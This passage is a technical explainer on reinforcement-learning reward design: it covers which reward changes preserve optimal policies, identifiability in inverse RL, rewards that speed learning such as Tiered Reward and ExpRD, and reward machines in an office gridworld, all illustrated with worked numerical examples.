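*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which changes preserve the whole ranking of policies. Both assume a fixed environment and discount factor.

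| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Yes | Yes |
| Shape with a potential | Yes | Yes |
| Redistribute over next states | Yes | Yes |
| Any other optimality-preserving change | Yes | No |

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If a step on a slippery floor succeeds with probability 0.9, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping has an expected value of 0.9. So does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for slipping. No policy can exploit the difference, because the agent can't control whether a step succeeds. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that can't happen, such as a jump from L to R.

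Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of the top three changes turns one into the other. In the three-cell corridor, moves always succeed, so redistribution affects only impossible transitions. A potential must leave a reward that depends only on the cell the agent enters. The agent can enter M from either L or R, so Φ(L) must equal Φ(R). It can end a step in L having started in L or M, so Φ(L) must equal Φ(M). The potential is therefore constant, so it only adds a constant to every reward. Once the reward is set to 0 for entering M and 1 for entering R, the ranking determines x exactly, whereas the optimal policy implies only that x is at most γ.

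The optimality-preserving changes form a much wider class. The designer chooses any number ψ(s) for each state, which will be its value under the new reward. For every action that was optimal, the new expected reward must equal ψ(s) minus γ times the expected ψ of the next state. For every other action it must be lower than that. Take ψ = 0 in L, 5 in M and −3 in R, with γ = 0.9, and let the reward depend on the move:

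| Cell | Reward for stepping right | Reward for stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5 | anything below 0 |
| M | 5 − 0.9 × (−3) = 7.7 | anything below 5 |
| R | −3 − 0.9 × (−3) = −0.3 | anything below −7.5 |

A designer could give a reward of 4.9 for going left from M and −4.5 for going right from L, and the only optimal policy would still be to go right everywhere. An agent that moves back and forth between L and M loses 4.5 and then gains 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41, a net loss of 0.09 per round trip.

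Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that applying an increasing function that maps zero to zero can change the optimal policy, even though it keeps the rewards in the same order. In the corridor, for example, taking square roots turns [0.85, 0, 1] into [0.92, 0, 1]. Because 0.92 is above the limit of 0.9, an agent in L now stays there.

### Constants in tasks that end

Adding a constant didn't change the optimal policy in Hungry-Thirsty, but it could in the five-cell corridor, where runs can end. Adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. That isn't allowed in the corridor, because final states must have a potential of 0.

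Take again the goal that pays 10 and ends the run, four steps from the agent, but without a subgoal on the way. At γ = 0.95, walking there is worth 8.57 and wandering forever is worth 0. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, the walk becomes worth

8.57 + (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 8.57 + 3.71 = 12.28,

but wandering forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The optimal policy now avoids the goal.

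The largest safe constant doesn't depend on the agent's distance from the goal. An agent that walks to the goal and one that wanders both earn c on every step until the walker arrives. The walker then has the goal reward of 10, while the wanderer keeps earning c, which is worth 0.95c/0.05 = 19c at the moment of arrival. The agent therefore avoids the goal if c is above 10/19, or about 0.53.

Subtracting a constant from every reward makes the agent hurry, which designers often want, but it can also make the agent choose the wrong exit. If a dead end that ends the run with zero reward is one step away, subtracting 4 from every reward makes the walk to the goal worth 8.57 − 14.84 = −6.27 and the step into the dead end worth −4, so the agent takes the dead end. This happens for any penalty above 3.16 per step.

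*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) tests an extra reward by treating it as the agent's only reward. If every policy is then optimal, adding the extra reward to any task's reward never changes the ranking of policies. Otherwise, it changes the optimal policies for at least one task reward. A constant reward of 1 per step passes this test in the three-cell corridor, because every policy collects it forever. It fails when a run can end, because longer runs collect more of it. Giving another 19 on the step that ends the run makes up for the 1 the agent would have collected on every later step, so every policy gains exactly 20.

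### When the layout changes

The corridor rewards [0.85, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] have the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, but their optimal policies differ if a second middle cell with reward 0 is added. Walking from L to R is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, while staying in L is worth 8.5 under the first reward and 0 under the second. An agent in L therefore stays there under the first reward and walks to R under the second.

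Rewards that rank all policies identically can also favour different policies once the floor changes. Suppose an agent on the slippery floor chooses between taking a step and taking a sure reward of 0.5, and the run ends after either choice. The step is worth 0.9 if success earns 1 and slipping earns 0. It is also worth 0.9 if success earns 0 and slipping earns 9, so both rewards favour the step. If someone dries the floor so that every step succeeds, the step is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and an agent with the second reward takes the sure 0.5.

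Even a slight change in the floor can give different optimal policies to two rewards that used to share one. Suppose success gives a reward of 100.9 and slipping gives −899.1. The expected reward is again 0.9 when the agent slips one time in ten, but it falls to −9.1 if the chance of slipping rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some pair of rewards with the same ranking before the change has different optimal policies after it. The proof allows rewards of any size, and smaller changes require more extreme rewards. A small change is therefore less of a risk when the designer knows that no single outcome can be worth 900.

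Potential shaping is safer in this respect. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that rewards related by a potential remain equivalent when the environment's dynamics change, because the shaping terms cancel along any route. But they cancel only if the agent uses the discount factor the designer wrote them for. Suppose the designer starts from [0, 0, 1] with γ = 0.9 and gives L a potential of −20 and the other cells 0. Each step spent in L then earns 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2, and leaving L earns 20. At γ = 0.9, staying in L is worth 20 and walking to R is worth 20 + 9 = 29. An agent with γ = 0.99 and the same shaped reward gets 200 for staying and 20 + 99 = 119 for walking, so it stays.

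### What behaviour reveals about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from an agent's behaviour. If the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows γ, watching the agent go right in every cell of the three-cell corridor tells the observer that r_R ≥ r_M and r_L ≤ (1 − γ)r_M + γr_R. The observer can't exclude [0, 0, 0] without assuming that an indifferent agent would sometimes go left. If the agent starts in M, the observer never sees what it would do in L. With rewards of 0 in M and 1 in R, the behaviour then fits any reward x in L up to 1, not just up to 0.9.

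More observations of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity, which remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. Skalse and Abate show that an observer can't, in general, infer from an optimal policy how the agent ranks the other policies, except in a world with one state and two actions.

An observer can learn more about the reward from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. In one common model, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus the value of the best action and β controls how often the agent makes mistakes. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent in L steps right 71% of the time if x = 0, 60% if x = 0.5 and 51% if x = 0.85. The observer can therefore infer x from these frequencies, which would be impossible if the agent always acted optimally. In general, under this model, the behaviour determines the reward up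 to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, so the observer can recover the full ranking of policies. But according to Skalse and Abate, the inferred ranking stays right only if the observer's model is correct in everything except the value of β. People's mistakes are unlikely to follow the formula so closely.

Even with noisy behaviour, the observer can't tell a goal from a habit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves this for a related model in which the agent also values keeping its choices random. In that model, the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward that reproduces the behaviour. If the agent goes right 60% of the time and left 40%, a reward of −0.51 for every step right and −0.92 for every step left explains this perfectly. Under that reward, the agent prefers stepping right but doesn't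 care about reaching R.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit such an agent. Leaving out its dependence on time, the formula is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ𝔼[ν(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, and ν can be any function of the state. It is the logarithm of the policy, shaped with the potential −ν. The paper narrows the choice by looking for a reward with a simple structure, such as one with few non-zero entries. Econometricians had met the same ambiguity earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the basic result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, so the ambiguity isn't a peculiarity of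 small grids.

Any method that returns a single reward must assume something beyond the observed policy. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that best separates that policy from the alternatives. At γ = 0.9, the advantage of going right, summed over the three cells, is 3.8r_R − 1.8r_M − 2r_L. If all entries must lie between −1 and 1, this sum is largest for [−1, −1, 1], which gives the same ranking of policies as [0, 0, 1]. An agent whose true reward was [0.85, 0, 1] would have behaved identically.

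*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several imperfect demonstrators. It requires that actions no demonstrator took be strictly worse, which would exclude [0, 0, 0], and then picks a reward that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be bad. In the corridor, if the demonstrator starts in M and goes right and the baseline always goes left, the gap is 10r_R − 10r_L. With entries between −1 and 1, every reward of the form [−1, m, 1] achieves the largest gap, so even this rule doesn't determine m. The paper states that its choice need not be unique.

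Some researchers no longer look for a single true reward. *Offline Inverse RL* credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the idea of computing the whole set of compatible rewards and choosing among them later. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers two players, one of whom responds to the other. Observing one fixed pair of policies may not determine the responding player's reward, so the method aims for a reward that produces approximately the same best responses.

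How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action or policy with the smallest loss under the worst compatible reward. Suppose the observer has seen the agent go right in the three-cell corridor and knows that M gives 0, R gives 1 and L gives x, where x is between 0 and 0.9. The observer must now choose an action from L in the corridor with two middle cells, where walking to R is worth 8.1 and staying is worth 10x. If the observer's method picks x = 0.85, it recommends staying, which loses 8.1 if x is really 0. Walking is the robust choice because it loses at most 0.9, when x is 0.9.

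Watching the agent in other environments can supply some of that information, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest. With k middle cells that each pay 0, an optimal agent in L walks to R if x is below γᵏ. If the agent walks when there are one or two middle cells and stays when there are three, x must lie between 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0.9² = 0.81.

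## Choosing, among correct rewards, one that is quick to learn from

Many rewards can fit the same policy, which makes it hard for an observer to infer the reward but gives a designer a choice. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman measured how much the choice matters on a small textbook grid with a goal cell and a lava cell. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They fixed a target policy and drew about 10 million random rewards, each assigning every cell a number between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, were correct, meaning that their optimal policy was the target. In the three-cell corridor, about 32% of such rewards are correct at γ = 0.9. The share is lower on the grid because every extra cell adds conditions that a reward has to meet.

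They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps under each correct reward and counted the steps on which the learner's preferred action matched the target. The counts differed considerably, although a fully trained agent would behave the same way under all the rewards.

### The action gap and the effective horizon

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman propose two properties that make a correct reward quick to learn from. The first is a large action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. With a large gap, a learner can still pick the right action when its estimates are rough. The second is a short effective horizon, which means the agent doesn't have to look far ahead to find the best action. They measure the horizon by lowering the discount factor from the environment's γ until the target policy stops being optimal, and they call the lowest value that keeps it optimal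 the subjective discount.

In the three-cell corridor, [0.85, 0, 1] has a smallest gap of only 0.05 at γ = 0.9, because an agent in L gains almost as much by staying as by going right. This reward's subjective discount is 0.85. For [0, 0, 1], the smallest gap is 0.9, and going right is the best policy at any discount factor above 0.

A linear programme can search for a reward with both properties. The designer picks a lower discount factor g. The programme then looks for rewards between −1 and 1 that make the target action better than every other action by at least δ, in every state, at both γ and g, with δ as large as possible. (Without the limits on the rewards, multiplying them all by ten would make the gap ten times larger.)

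In the corridor, one can solve this by hand. The best rewards for L and R are −1 and 1, which leaves two conditions on r_M:

1 + g + (1 − g)r_M ≥ δ and 1 − r_M ≥ δ.

Setting both sides equal to δ gives r_M = −g/(2 − g) and δ = 2/(2 − g).

| Lower discount factor g | Best reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 0, 1] | 1 |
| 0.5 | [−1, −0.33, 1] | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | [−1, −0.82, 1] | 1.82 |

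A shorter horizon therefore reduces the gap. At g = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the rewards must rise at every step, and M's value must be halfway between the other two.

On the textbook grid, the random search found subjective discounts as low as about 0.55, while the linear programme reached effectively 0. The linear programme's reward was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava. With this reward, Q-learning preferred the target action 88,364 times over 100,000 steps, about 6% more than the 83,666 times with the usual −0.04, 1 and −1. When Sowerby, Zhou and Littman varied g, however, learning was fastest at an intermediate value. They suggest that a moderately short horizon acts as a kind of regularisation. The shrinking action gap in the table may also be part of the reason.

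### Penalties and subgoals on a chain of 60 cells

Their other tests used γ = 0.95 and a row of 60 cells, with the start at the left end and the goal at the right. They compared a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 on every step before it, and a combination of the two.

The smallest action gap is at the left end, where moving left hits the wall and wastes a step. Under the goal reward, this delays the 1 by a step, which lowers the return by 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0024. Under the penalty, the agent receives one more penalty at the end of its walk, which lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, twenty times as much. The combination has a gap of 0.0509. Q-learning did about equally well with the penalty and the combination, and both beat the goal reward.

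The penalty also makes the agent explore, as the negative rewards for hunger did in Singh and colleagues' search. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman cite a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons that, when moves always succeed, learning time with the penalty grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For this chain, that product is 7,200.

The paper reports a subjective discount of 0.925 for the penalty, but this comes from an extra requirement that the action gap be at least 0.01. The gap is γ⁵⁹, which falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.925. Without the requirement, the penalty would make walking right optimal at any discount factor above 0. So on this chain, the subjective discount is largely another measure of the action gap.

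Next they made every third cell a subgoal. The obvious design gives all 19 subgoals the same reward, and they found that −0.7 works, though only narrowly, if other cells give −1 and the goal gives 1. Stepping on and off a subgoal gives an average reward of −0.85 per step, while walking towards the goal gives −0.9, so only the reward at the goal makes walking there better than looping. From the first subgoal, walking to the goal is worth −17.03 and looping forever is worth −17.08. Q-learning was slower with these subgoal rewards than with the combination of goal reward and penalty, which has no subgoals.

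The linear programme instead produced subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal. This lowered the subjective discount from 0.951 to 0.823, and learning was much faster. When the reward was allowed to vary by cell, the subjective discount fell to 0.213. All the rewards before the goal were negative, to keep the agent from lingering. But another dense reward, with an action gap near zero, did much worse, so having a reward in every cell isn't enough to make learning fast.

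### Tiered Reward

The linear programme needs the target policy and the transition probabilities. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, ask the designer only to sort the states into ranked tiers. They start with three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), and the run ends when the agent reaches an obstacle or a goal.

When moves can slip, one policy may reach the goal more often but also fall into lava more often, so it isn't obvious which policy is best. Zhou and colleagues rule out a policy only if another dominates it. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs at some point. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

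Putting the three rewards in the right order doesn't guarantee such a policy. Of 1,000 random rewards with lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal, 90.5% led to a dominated policy on the textbook grid. The following rule is sufficient:

r_obstacle < r_ordinary/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from moving among ordinary states forever. The table applies the rule at γ = 0.9 to three rewards from the paper.

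| Lava, ordinary, goal | Wandering forever | Meets the rule? | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 0.5 | 0 | Yes | Pareto-optimal |
| −1, −0.1, 1 | −1 | No, equal to lava | Pareto-optimal |
| −1, −0.9, 0 | −9 | No | Dominated |

In the last row, the penalty for wandering is so large that ending the run in lava can be better than continuing. The reward in the middle row breaks the rule but still works.

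The proof compares early and late arrivals. With rewards of −2 for lava, −0.1 for ordinary cells and 1 for the goal, reaching the goal is worth 0.8 after one step and 0.62 after two, while reaching lava is worth −1.9 after one step and −1.81 after two. Under the rule, reaching a goal is always worth more when it happens sooner, and hitting an obstacle always lowers the return less when it happens later. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore have a higher return, which is impossible. The designer must still decide how much risk is acceptable, since the first two rewards in the table lead to different policies, and the policy from the first avoids lava more carefully.

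With more than three tiers, numbered from worst to best, the rule becomes

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … ≤ 0.

To satisfy it, Zhou and colleagues give the goal 0 and work downwards, dividing each reward by 1 − γ and subtracting a small constant. With a constant of 5 and five tiers, this gives:

| Tier | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −15 | −505 |
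| 2 | −35 | −50,505 |
| 1 | −75 | −5,050,505 |

At γ = 0.5, one step in tier 2 brings a penalty of 35, while staying in tier 3 forever brings a total discounted penalty of 30. The agent therefore moves to higher tiers as fast as it can and avoids dropping to lower ones.

One test of Tiered Reward used the flag world of Ng, Harada and Russell, with five tiers for the number of flags collected and a sixth for the goal. Q-learning reached the goal fastest with Tiered Reward. An action penalty of −1 per step, with 1 for the goal, was second. An agent given the action penalty plus shaping, with the tier rewards as its potential, was slower by orders of magnitude.

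The shaped agent failed because the potential was so negative. At γ = 0.9, the first tier has a potential of about −1,111, so every step spent there without picking up a flag earned −1 + 111.1 = 110.1. With estimates starting at zero, the agent had little incentive to try new actions. When all estimates started at 100,000, every agent explored, and the one using Tiered Reward still learned fastest. But the shaped learner was then equivalent, by Wiewiora's result, to an action-penalty learner with estimates starting between 98,889 and 100,000. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about shaping with a well-chosen potential, and Zhou and colleagues say they don't mean to argue against shaping.

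Tiered Reward was also tested with three tiers, on agents trained with PPO on images of three gridworlds. It did best in all of them, although in the one with four rooms it started more slowly than shaping and results varied widely between runs.

### A few informative rewards

Rati Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adds a requirement, absent from the previous methods, that only a few states carry a reward, so that people can read and check the design. The designer starts from the original reward and an optimal policy for it. The new reward must keep that policy optimal and must not make any bad action optimal.

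Devidze scores how informative a reward is by measuring the target action's lead in return over the alternatives, counting only the rewards within a few steps. If this lead is smaller than the action's full lead in the original task, the shortfall counts against the reward. In the five-cell corridor at γ = 0.9, going forward from cell 1 has a full lead of 0.81, but it has no lead when only the next two rewards are counted. Shaping with the true values gives the full lead in the next reward alone and gets the best possible score, 0, but it generally puts a reward in nearly every state.

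Devidze's method, ExpRD, therefore limits the number of states with rewards. It adds these states one at a time, each time choosing the state that most improves the score and recalculating all the rewards. The main test used a seven-by-seven board of four rooms. The original reward gives 10 for moving right from the goal cell in the top right corner. Moves go wrong with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.95. The table gives the average number of training runs Q-learning needed to reach a given share of the best expected reward.

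| Reward | States with a reward | Score | Runs to 25% | Runs to 75% | Runs to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Handwritten subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | Never | Never |
| ExpRD, same subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, three states of its own choice | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, five states of its own choice | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
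| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with values from the handwritten reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Shaping with the true values | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The handwritten reward gave 1 for the right action and −1 for other actions at the four gaps between rooms and in the centre of one room. An agent could probably exploit it by going back and forth through a gap, as in the earlier example of a loop around a subgoal, which also used rewards of 1 and 10. ExpRD's reward for the same subgoals did not have this problem. When ExpRD chose the states itself, it picked the gaps without being told they mattered.

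The score is only a rough guide to learning speed. Shaping with values from the handwritten reward scored slightly worse than ExpRD with five states, but it reached 95% in 146 runs, while ExpRD needed 822. Two rewards scored 0, but one took six times as many runs as the other.

Devidze also tested a task with ordered steps, in which an agent on a line has to pick up a key near one end before going to a goal at the other. The agent didn't learn the task from the original reward, but it did with rewards in five regions. One of these was a large reward for picking up the key, which the agent could collect only once because it never lost the key.

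### What the designer has to know already

The linear programme and ExpRD both need the transition probabilities and a target policy for every state. A designer who has these could give the agent the policy instead of training it. Zhou and colleagues similarly call the linear programme impractical and note that ExpRD needs information that is often unavailable.

Devidze's main answer is that the learner may be a person, such as a student in an educational game or a surgeon training on a simulator. Nobody can copy a policy into a person, but a few clear rewards may help the person learn. This is a good reason to want such a method, though the thesis tests only simulated agents and leaves studies with people for later.

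A designer may also know the solution to a simpler version of the task. For the key task, Devidze computed the rewards on a line cut into 20 pieces, and the agent then learned on a more finely divided line. The findings from the 60-cell chain are similarly useful, because a designer can penalise steps and give later subgoals larger rewards without knowing the optimal policy. The resulting rewards still need checking, since a step penalty, for example, can send the agent into a dead end.

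Tiered Reward needs less knowledge, but it relies heavily on the ranking. Suppose a designer ranks cells by their distance from the goal and a wall forces the agent to step back before it can go forward. At γ = 0.5, an agent in tier 3 would receive a penalty of 35 for stepping back into tier 2, but a total discounted penalty of only 30 for staying where it is, so it does better to stay and never reaches the goal. This may help explain why learning got slower with more than five tiers in the four-room world, where Zhou and colleagues ranked cells by distance and ignored walls. They attribute the slowdown to rounding. In an empty room, and in a world where tiers stood for completed subgoals, more tiers generally helped.

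Needs that return cause a worse problem. In Hungry-Thirsty, a natural ranking puts being hungry and thirsty at the bottom, being only hungry in the middle and being sated at the top. At γ = 0.99, the recipe above turns this into the reward vector [−505, −5, 0, 0]. With the food three moves away, the left side of the inequality for shuttling is 11 × 0.271 × (−505) = −1,505 and the right side is 10.271 × (−5) = −51, so the optimal policy is to stay at the water and never eat. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires the agent to remain in the top tier once it gets there. The ranking is sensible, but no ranking can express the designer's willingness to accept some thirst in exchange for meals.

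Devidze's last method, ExpLORS, needs no expert. The agent learns its own extra rewards from its returns and adds a bonus for rarely visited states. For a simplified learner on a chain with 20 cells to the right of the start and 40 to the left, the thesis proves that learning takes at least 524,288 steps on average without the bonus. It takes 1,240 with the bonus alone and at most 62 with both the bonus and the learned rewards. In experiments with a small distracting reward of 0.01, methods without the bonus could settle on a poor policy.

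### Fast for which learner?

How quickly an agent learns from a reward arguably depends on its learning algorithm as well as the reward. In the flag world, for example, changing only the starting estimates removed most of the shaped agent's handicap. The advantage of step penalties on the chain also depends on estimates that start at zero. Singh and colleagues built this dependence into their search by scoring each reward over the whole lifetime of one learner, and Booth and colleagues found rewards in Hungry-Thirsty that suited one algorithm but not another.

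Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe Tiered Reward as independent of the algorithm. Besides Q-learning and PPO, they tried R-max, which builds a model of the environment and treats every action as extremely valuable until the agent has tried it a few times. On four gridworlds, more tiers sped up R-max much as they sped up Q-learning. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman also mention preliminary results with R-max that agree with their findings. So R-max gets some of the benefit too, probably because learning is easier for any algorithm when the agent has to look only a few steps ahead.

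Even with a fixed algorithm, the best reward can depend on what the learner already does. Devidze tested this in the four rooms with an adaptive method that redesigns the rewards during training to suit the learner's current policy. The learners all used the same algorithm, but in one experiment their starting policies made five different kinds of mistake at the gaps between rooms. The adaptive rewards led to faster learning than the fixed ExpRD reward, and the advantage was larger for this mixed group than for a single learner that started by moving at random.

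## Coffee, mail and office: rewards that must remember what has been done

In the flag world, the designer could reward each pickup correctly because the state recorded how many flags the agent had collected. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a general way to specify rewards that depend on what the agent has already done. Its main example is an office gridworld with coffee, mail, an office and decorations. The agent moves in four directions. It picks up coffee or mail by entering the right cell, delivers what it carries by entering the office, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. The tasks include delivering coffee, delivering mail, and delivering both.

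### Why a reward for cells is not enough

A small version of the office task has three cells in a row, with the coffee machine on the left, a hall in the middle and the office on the right. The agent starts in the hall, and the run ends when it enters the office. To deliver coffee, it has to step left to the machine, return to the hall, and then step right. As with thirst, a policy based only on the current cell has the same action probabilities on both visits to the hall. An agent that steps left from the hall with probability 0.9, and right otherwise, delivers coffee in 90% of runs but visits the machine nine times on average.

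Giving the agent a memory doesn't help if the reward still depends only on the cell. Suppose entering the office gives 1, entering the coffee cell gives b, and γ = 0.9. These are the returns from the hall:

| Visits to the coffee machine | b = 0.1 | b = 0.19 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.91 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Two | 0.84 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Endless | 0.53 | 1 | 1.58 |

One visit beats none if b + 0.81 > 1, or b > 0.19. But after that visit the agent is back in the hall with the same rewards ahead of it, so every further visit is worth making too, and no value of b makes a single visit the best choice.

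### A machine for coffee and mail

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that moves from node to node when certain events happen and sets the reward accordingly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set P of events by four things (plus a list of final nodes, if the task ends):

- a finite set U of nodes
- a starting node u₀
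- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next node if the machine is in node u and the events in σ have just occurred
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

The designer also supplies a labelling function L, which lists the events that occur on each step. In the more general version, each node selects a whole reward function, so the reward can also depend on the agent's position or action.

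The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has five nodes. Any event missing from the table leaves the node unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

| Node | Done so far | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Nothing | Mail | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | Coffee | Mail | u₃ | 0 |
| u₂ | Mail | Coffee | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ | Coffee and mail | Office | u₄ | 1 |
| u₄ | Delivered | – | – | – |

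To make the agent avoid decorations as well, the designer can add a failure node. Breaking a decoration at any unfinished node leads to the failure node, and the agent then receives no reward.

In this example, five cells lie in a row: coffee, hall 1, office, hall 2 and mail. The agent starts in hall 1 and happens to go right first.

| Move | Cell entered | Node afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
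| 1 | Office | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Hall 2 | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | Mail | u₂ | 0 |
| 4 | Hall 2 | u₂ | 0 |
| 5 | Office | u₂ | 0 |
| 6 | Hall 1 | u₂ | 0 |
| 7 | Coffee | u₃ | 0 |
| 8 | Hall 1 | u₃ | 0 |
| 9 | Office | u₄ | 1 |

The agent enters the office three times but earns a reward only the third time. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Fetching the coffee first takes seven moves and gives a return of 0.9⁶ = 0.53. The best move from the office cell also depends on the node, since an agent with only coffee should go right and an agent with only mail should go left.

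### Pairing the cell with the node

The reward in this run isn't Markov on cells, because entering the office can give 0 or 1 depending on the past. It is Markov on pairs of a cell and a node. If the agent takes action a in cell s while the machine is in node u, the probability of reaching the pair (s′, u′) is

p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The cell changes as before, and the event then determines the next node. The pairs of cell and node therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process, so value iteration and Q-learning work as usual. An ordinary reward is a machine with one node. The thirst flag in Hungry-Thirsty is a small memory of the same kind.

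Remembering what has been done requires a larger table. The smallest office map in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) is 12 by 9, or 108 cells. With five nodes there are 540 cell-node pairs, so a learner with four actions needs 2,160 estimates instead of 432.

The number of nodes grows faster with the number of subgoals when the agent can choose their order. Ten subgoals in a fixed order need 11 nodes, one for each amount of progress. If the agent may complete them in any order, the machine needs 1,024 nodes, one for each possible set of completed subgoals.

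A machine with finitely many nodes has a finite memory. It can reward the third coffee delivery differently from the first two, but it can't give a reward equal to the number of deliveries so far if that number has no limit. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, such a machine can reward different kinds of history differently only if regular expressions can tell them apart.

### One step of experience, several lessons

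Q-learning on pairs treats the office with coffee and the office without it as unrelated states, so it learns the same map again for every node. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by using what the machine makes known in advance. After a real step from s to s′, the learner can read off the machine which node and reward would have followed from every other node. It then makes the Q-learning correction for all of them:

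Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + η [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ] for every u in U,

where σ is the set of events on that step and u′ = δᵤ(u, σ). The 2018 paper calls the method QRM. The 2020 paper has a version called CRM, for "counterfactual experiences for reward machines", which is identical when the learner stores its estimates in a table.

The nine-move run shows the effect of this when η = 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. On the first move the agent enters the office with nothing and earns nothing. The same move would have earned 1 in node u₃, so the estimate for stepping right from hall 1 with both items rises to 0.5 before the agent has picked anything up. By the end of the run that estimate is 0.75, and the estimate for stepping right from the coffee machine with both items is 0.225. Ordinary Q-learning ends the same run with only one non-zero estimate, 0.5 for the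 last move.

The imagined steps don't bias the estimates, because the chance of getting from s to s′ is the same in every node. So the usual proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy still applies.

### Shaping from the machine

The machine can also supply a potential. In the 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat it as a tiny Markov decision process in which the agent can trigger any event at will, and compute the value v of each node by value iteration. For the task of delivering coffee alone, at γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards. They set Φ = −v, and Φ = 0 once the run is over. A step that leaves the node unchanged then gives an extra

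0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 before the coffee, and 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 after it.

They argue that the higher figure gives the agent an incentive to fetch the coffee.

The minus sign is odd, since the ideal potential is the value itself. With −v, the agent also gets an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1 for ending the run by breaking a decoration. The shaping theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but it doesn't explain why learning got faster.

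The starting estimates probably do. They were all 2 in these experiments, although no return can exceed 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the potential lowers them to 1.1 before the coffee and 1 after it. Those values are still high enough to make the agent explore, and they leave it less to correct. If the estimates had started at 0, the same potential would have lowered them to −0.9 and −1, and the agent might have stuck with the first action it tried.

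### Results in the office

In the 2018 experiment, agents practised four tasks in turn: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four marked cells. There were 30 trials of 50,000 steps each, with γ = 0.9. QRM soon learned optimal policies for all four tasks, but Q-learning on pairs had not found them by the end.

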